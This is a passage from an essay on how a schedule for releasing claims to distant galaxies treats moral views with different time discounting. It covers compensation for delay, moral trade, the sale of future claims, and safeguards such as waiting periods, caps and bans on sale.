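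On the ten-tranche schedule, a view with a quarter share and a discount rate of 1% keeps 13.7% of its value. If the designers gave it every unit released after year 0, it would still keep only about 25%. But a view with a 2% share would need only about half of the second tranche to recover its whole loss.

These figures hold only if value rises in proportion to resources and the reserve doesn't grow. If it takes four times the resources to do twice as much good by a view's standards, the limits are half as long, so the limit for a quarter share at 1% is 69 years. If the reserve grows at rate *g*, we replace *r* with *r* − *g*. With *r* at 1% and *g* at 0.5%, the limit for a quarter share doubles to 277 years, and if *g* is at least as high as *r*, there is no limit. The number of stars in the reserve won't increase, so that growth would have to come from better ways of using them.

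The same reasoning covers views that don't discount at a constant rate. A larger share can make up for a delay only if the weight *w*(*T*) is at least *s*. If a view's weight never falls below 1/5 and its original share is at most 1/5, the designers can compensate it at any date by giving it up to five times as much. With a floor of 1/500, they can compensate a view at any date only if its original share is 0.2% or less. Time-neutral followers of the total view need much less compensation. On Christiano's rough figure, they lose about a millionth of the value by waiting a thousand years, so increasing their share by about a millionth would be enough.

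### Payments that arrive after people have died

If a view's weight has fallen to zero, no increase in its later share can help it. The present-claims view's weight falls to zero once the people who were suffering in year 0 have died.

Followers of views that count only existing people have good reason to reject the formula's answer. Under Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate and an average of 40 years left to live, a quarter of the original group would still be alive after 55 years. If the view's original share was a quarter, the designers could then give everything to the survivors. The total benefit would be the same as without the delay, but the three quarters who had died would have received nothing.

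The designers might reply that they owe compensation to the view rather than to particular people. A movement devoted to relieving pain could receive a double share in year 100 and spend it on whoever is in pain then. That would be a good use of the resources, but it probably wouldn't answer the original complaint. If claims to resources belong to people, helping later patients doesn't compensate the earlier ones who went without. Similarly, when a court orders a factory to pay the widow of a man killed by its machinery, the money may replace her lost income, but it can't compensate him.

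If claims belong to views, the compensation does go to the right recipient. But we then have to value it by that view's own standards, and it is worth nothing by the standards of the present-claims view. This reply works better for discounters, who give later benefits some weight, and very well for the least-suffering view, on which it doesn't matter whose pain the movement relieves.

A promise of resources in year 100 can still help someone who will be dead by then if she can find a buyer who will give her something sooner in exchange.

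### Trade between people with different moral views

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term *moral trade* for an exchange made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the same cause if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important, and both think the world is better for it.

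Only one party to a trade needs a moral motive. Victoria could pay a stranger to become a vegetarian, and she would gain morally while the stranger gained financially. A follower of the total view could buy a distant galaxy from someone who wants the money for a house.

Forethought lists differences in patience among the reasons to trade that would still apply in a technologically advanced society. Some groups might want tradeable goods soon, perhaps to help people who are already alive, while others might not care when they get theirs. Investors might trade less once superintelligent advisers gave them similar forecasts, but better forecasts wouldn't remove a disagreement about how much the future matters.

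Ord says trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping to his diet. He could assure her by letting her check or by putting down money he would forfeit if he broke the deal. She also has to know that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. No contract can settle that, and it gets harder to judge the longer the deal lasts.

Selling a claim largely avoids this second difficulty, because the buyer of a galaxy knows that the seller would otherwise have kept it or sold it to someone else. The difficulty returns when people trade promises about behaviour. Followers of the least-suffering view might give up distant galaxies in return for a promise that settlers there won't create minds that suffer. But they would need to know that the settlers had intended to create such minds. Some settlers might even announce cruel plans to get something in return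 for dropping them. Forethought warns that threats of this kind could destroy much of the value that trade creates, especially on views that give more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones.

### How much a sale can bring

Suppose ten views have agreed on equal shares of the ten-tranche schedule, and each tranche contains 100 units. Every view gets 10 units in year 0 and 90 later. One view discounts at 1% a year, and the other nine are time-neutral.

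The discounter values the 90 later units at about 3.7 present units, and so gains by selling them for anything more. If a holder of one of the time-neutral views buys them for 6 present units, the discounter ends up with 16 present units instead of the equivalent of 13.7. The buyer gives up 6 units and gets 90, raising their total from 100 to 184.

Competition among the nine time-neutral views could raise the number of present units the discounter receives for each later unit. A time-neutral view loses nothing by trading one present unit for one later unit, and the nine have 90 present units between them. If they traded all 90 at that rate, the discounter would end up with 100 units in year 0, the same as it would have had without the delay.

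But this works only because there is just one discounter. A sale moves present resources between owners but does not create more of them. The table shows the most that each discounting view could keep if together these views obtained as much of the first two tranches as they wanted without leaving the time-neutral views worse off.

| Discounting views among the ten | Most that each could keep |
|---|---|
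| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 9 | 15% |
| 10 | 13.7%, the same as without trade |

The same limit applies when individuals trade. Suppose everyone starts with equal wealth on Earth and an equal claim to the galaxies. If half of them sell their claims, the buyers can at most double the sellers' present wealth. If nine tenths want to sell, the buyers can increase the sellers' wealth by only 11%, even if they spend everything they own.

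A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that most people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to tempt them. That could be right if people value distant galaxies highly, but if they don't, the shortage of money would make galaxies very cheap. Forethought imagines a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait and buys most of them, though he has only a tiny part of the world's wealth. A few patient buyers might acquire most of the universe in the same way.

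The price also depends on whether buyers trust the claims. If a claim has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, a time-neutral buyer should treat a unit due in a thousand years as worth 0.37 units today, and one due in ten thousand years as worth less than a ten-thousandth. The buyer would be almost as reluctant to pay for late resources as someone with a discount rate of 0.1%. Reliable guards, such as the AIs that Forethought wants on every probe, would therefore also help people with urgent views by making their claims worth buying, even if those people never use the galaxies.

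A sale that benefits both sides doesn't show that the schedule was fair. Ord explains that people judge a moral trade against what would happen if they didn't trade, which here is the schedule itself. The discounter who accepts 16 units is better off than with the 13.7 they would get by not trading, but would have had 100 without the delay.

Trade could also give patient people a reason to prefer later dates. Someone who discounts at 1% a year would want at least 0.61 present units to sell a unit due in 50 years, but only 0.37 for one due in a century and almost nothing for one due in a thousand years. People who expect to buy claims would therefore gain if the assembly postponed the releases before sales began.

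### A small version of the same trade

In 2025 someone in the effective altruism community proposed a trade between donors who expect advanced AI at different times. Alice thinks it will probably arrive within five years and lead to catastrophe, so she wants money for AI safety now. Bob thinks it is far off and that global health charities will remain the best use of donations for decades. Bob would give to AI safety until 2030. If no catastrophe had happened by then, Alice would repay him with interest by giving to global health.

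For example, Bob might give $10,000 at the start. At 5% interest, Alice would owe global health about $12,800 after five years. This is an excellent deal for Alice if she sees only a 20% chance that she will have to pay, and it is also a good deal for Bob if he thinks the chance is 95%.

Alice and Bob trade because they disagree about when AI will arrive, not because Alice discounts the future. They could have identical moral views and still make this trade, so it would not be moral trade in Ord's sense. But as in the sale of a distant claim, she gets resources when she thinks they are most useful, and he gets more of them by waiting.

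One reader asked why Alice doesn't borrow from a bank and donate the money. The proposer answered that she might be wrong about AI and unable to repay the loan, and that Bob might give her more time than a bank would. But this leniency would make the trade riskier for Bob, and if he enforced the debt strictly, the trade would be little different from a bank loan.

Bob also risks paying for donations that Alice would have made anyway. If AI turns out to be slow or harmless, she might switch to global health even without the trade.

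A bank can lend to Alice because it expects her to have an income, but someone who wants to borrow against a star due in a thousand years can offer only the star as security. People with urgent views could borrow instead of selling their future shares outright, but lenders would have to give up present resources, and borrowing wouldn't increase the total.

### Why people might regret selling

Forethought worries that people who sell nearly all their future resources for earlier consumption may later wish they had been more patient. Others might not understand what they owned, or might sell under pressure. Such mistakes would be especially hard to repair if AI did most of the work, because people could no longer earn back what they had lost. We already stop children from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts, even when they want to, because we doubt they understand what they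 would be giving up.

Russia's privatisation in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent. As Forethought recounts it, the government gave every citizen an equal number of vouchers, each representing a share of the national wealth. Most people had little experience of stock markets and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. Ownership ended up with a small group of insiders. The critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue thinks the same would happen if people could freely sell their claims to galaxies.

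The comparison is good, but ignorance was only part of the problem. Even a Russian who knew exactly what a voucher was worth might have sold it to buy food. An income would have helped such a person more than a lesson in finance. An early release that covered medicine, food and housing would likewise protect people from having to sell galaxies to stay alive.

Selling a future share at a low price is also not always a mistake. Someone who discounts at 1% a year and sells a unit of resources due in a thousand years for a hundredth of a present unit receives more than 200 times what they think the future unit is worth. An observer could not tell this sale from one in which the seller was cheated.

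As with early release, though, the view's later followers bear the loss, and they may resent the sale of resources they would have valued.

### Whether buying distant stars cheaply exploits the sellers

Some people care hardly more about a billion galaxies than about one. In an online discussion, someone asked whether effective altruists, who tend to care about scale, would be taking advantage of these people by buying up the stars. One objector compared it to learning that a drought is coming and buying the rivers from neighbouring villagers who haven't heard, when a decent person would warn them and share the water.

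The person who raised the question replied that the villagers lack a fact that would change their minds, whereas someone can know every fact about galaxies and still not want many of them. He imagined a planet with two alien species, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants only to protect a sacred teacup. The paperclip-makers take the rest of the universe, leave the teacup's guardians a region 100 light-years across, and promise never to take a gamble that endangers the cup. This does not seem to exploit the guardians, and it is hard to see why they would be better off with half the universe full of teacups.

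The reply seems right about sellers whose wants really are limited. But some of what people don't know about galaxies is factual. The epilogue's critic argues that a person's resources will eventually determine how long they can live, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. If so, a woman who sells her galaxy because she has no use for a larger house is in much the same position as the villagers, since she may be selling most of her own life without realising it.

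A buyer could answer the objection that sellers are ignorant by telling them everything relevant the buyer knows, including what others are paying. Informed sellers might still be poor or ill enough to accept a terrible price. A dying man who trades a galaxy for a course of medicine understands the bargain, but forbidding the sale would leave him without the medicine. A scheme that gave him the medicine would serve him better than a ban.

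The deal could also become unfair to the sellers' descendants, who may care more about the stars than their ancestors did. One participant suggested reserving some room for new colonies and letting people move between the two regions if they follow the local rules. The buyers could also eventually become strong enough to take Earth as well, so the sellers need a guarantee that doesn't depend on the buyers' goodwill.

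### Safeguards and what they cost urgent views

The mildest safeguard is a waiting period before anyone may sell. According to the critic, the scenario's space supplement suggests one but acknowledges that it is somewhat paternalistic. A waiting period gives people time to learn what their claims are worth and to resist pressure. A ten-year wait reduces the value of the eventual payment by about 10% for someone who discounts at 1%, and by 26% for someone who discounts at 3%, while someone with five years to live could not sell at all.

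The critic would go further and make claims *inalienable*, so that their owners could not sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits or most pension rights. The critic expects almost everyone to find some use for their share, such as mining it and sending the output home.

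The comparison with pensions only partly supports the ban. A pension rule protects a worker's own old age, but a claim due in year 1,000 does nothing for a seller who will die in forty years. If medicine lets people live for 1,400 years on average, about half of today's owners will still be alive in year 1,000, and the comparison is much more convincing. Sending the output home doesn't help urgent views either, since it can't arrive before people are allowed to start mining.

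A ban on sales wouldn't prevent every exchange. Forethought notes that people could still trade political influence if they controlled resources collectively. Selling votes is illegal in most democracies, but swapping them is often allowed. Ord describes websites that let supporters of Al Gore and Ralph Nader in different states swap votes in an American presidential election. A federal appeals court later found these swaps lawful. An urgent movement could support its neighbours' plans for the later tranches in return for their votes on how to use the first one. This is useful for movements with many voters, but not for small ones.

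Forethought prefers to allow some early deals, with safeguards. One option is to cap the share of a future claim that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10%. The table applies this cap and the other restrictions to the single urgent view in the earlier example, assuming the best price it could get. The last column is for a view concerned only with people who will die within ten years.

| Rule | Kept at 1% a year | Kept at 3% a year | Kept if everyone dies within ten years |
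|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sale after ten years | 91% | 77% | 10% |
| Sale of up to 10% of later claims | 23% | 19% | 19% |
| No sale | 13.7% | 10.5% | 10% |

The cap protects sellers from losing everything, but it makes the discounter keep 81 later units that it values very little. Forethought also mentions capping how much any one person can own. That would be better for urgent views, because it limits concentrated ownership without limiting how much anyone can sell. It might still lower prices by excluding the richest buyers.

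Another possibility is to let people sell only if they pass a test of whether they understand the deal. A factual test would suit informed discounters well. But Forethought would ideally like the test to screen for wisdom and for "reflectiveness over impulsiveness". An examiner who considers pure time preference unreasonable might fail discounters for holding the view that makes them want to sell.

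Courts could also cancel sales afterwards. Forethought suggests voiding a deal if one party seriously misjudged it given what people could have known at the time, and would apply this more widely than existing rules on duress or mistake. A seller's later regret would not be enough. But misjudgement and regret could be hard to tell apart after a long period of reflection. If most people came to believe that discounting future lives is an error, they might regard every discounter's sale as a misjudgement. Buyers would anticipate this and offer less. A buyer who expected a 50% chance of losing the galaxy, with no refund because the seller had already spent the money, would offer half as much.

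All these rules prevent some bad bargains, but they also restrict the only transaction that could turn an urgent view's late resources into early ones. They are easier to defend when the seller is confused than when the seller understands the deal and would use it to help people who are about to die.

A trustee could protect sellers with fewer drawbacks by offering to buy claims at a guaranteed minimum price. Nobody would then have to accept the trivial sums that Russians got for their vouchers, and people who didn't want to sell could keep their claims. But the trustee would need present resources to pay sellers, and could get them only by setting aside part of the first tranche. Giving people with urgent views a fair price would therefore require the early release that the designers had hoped to avoid.
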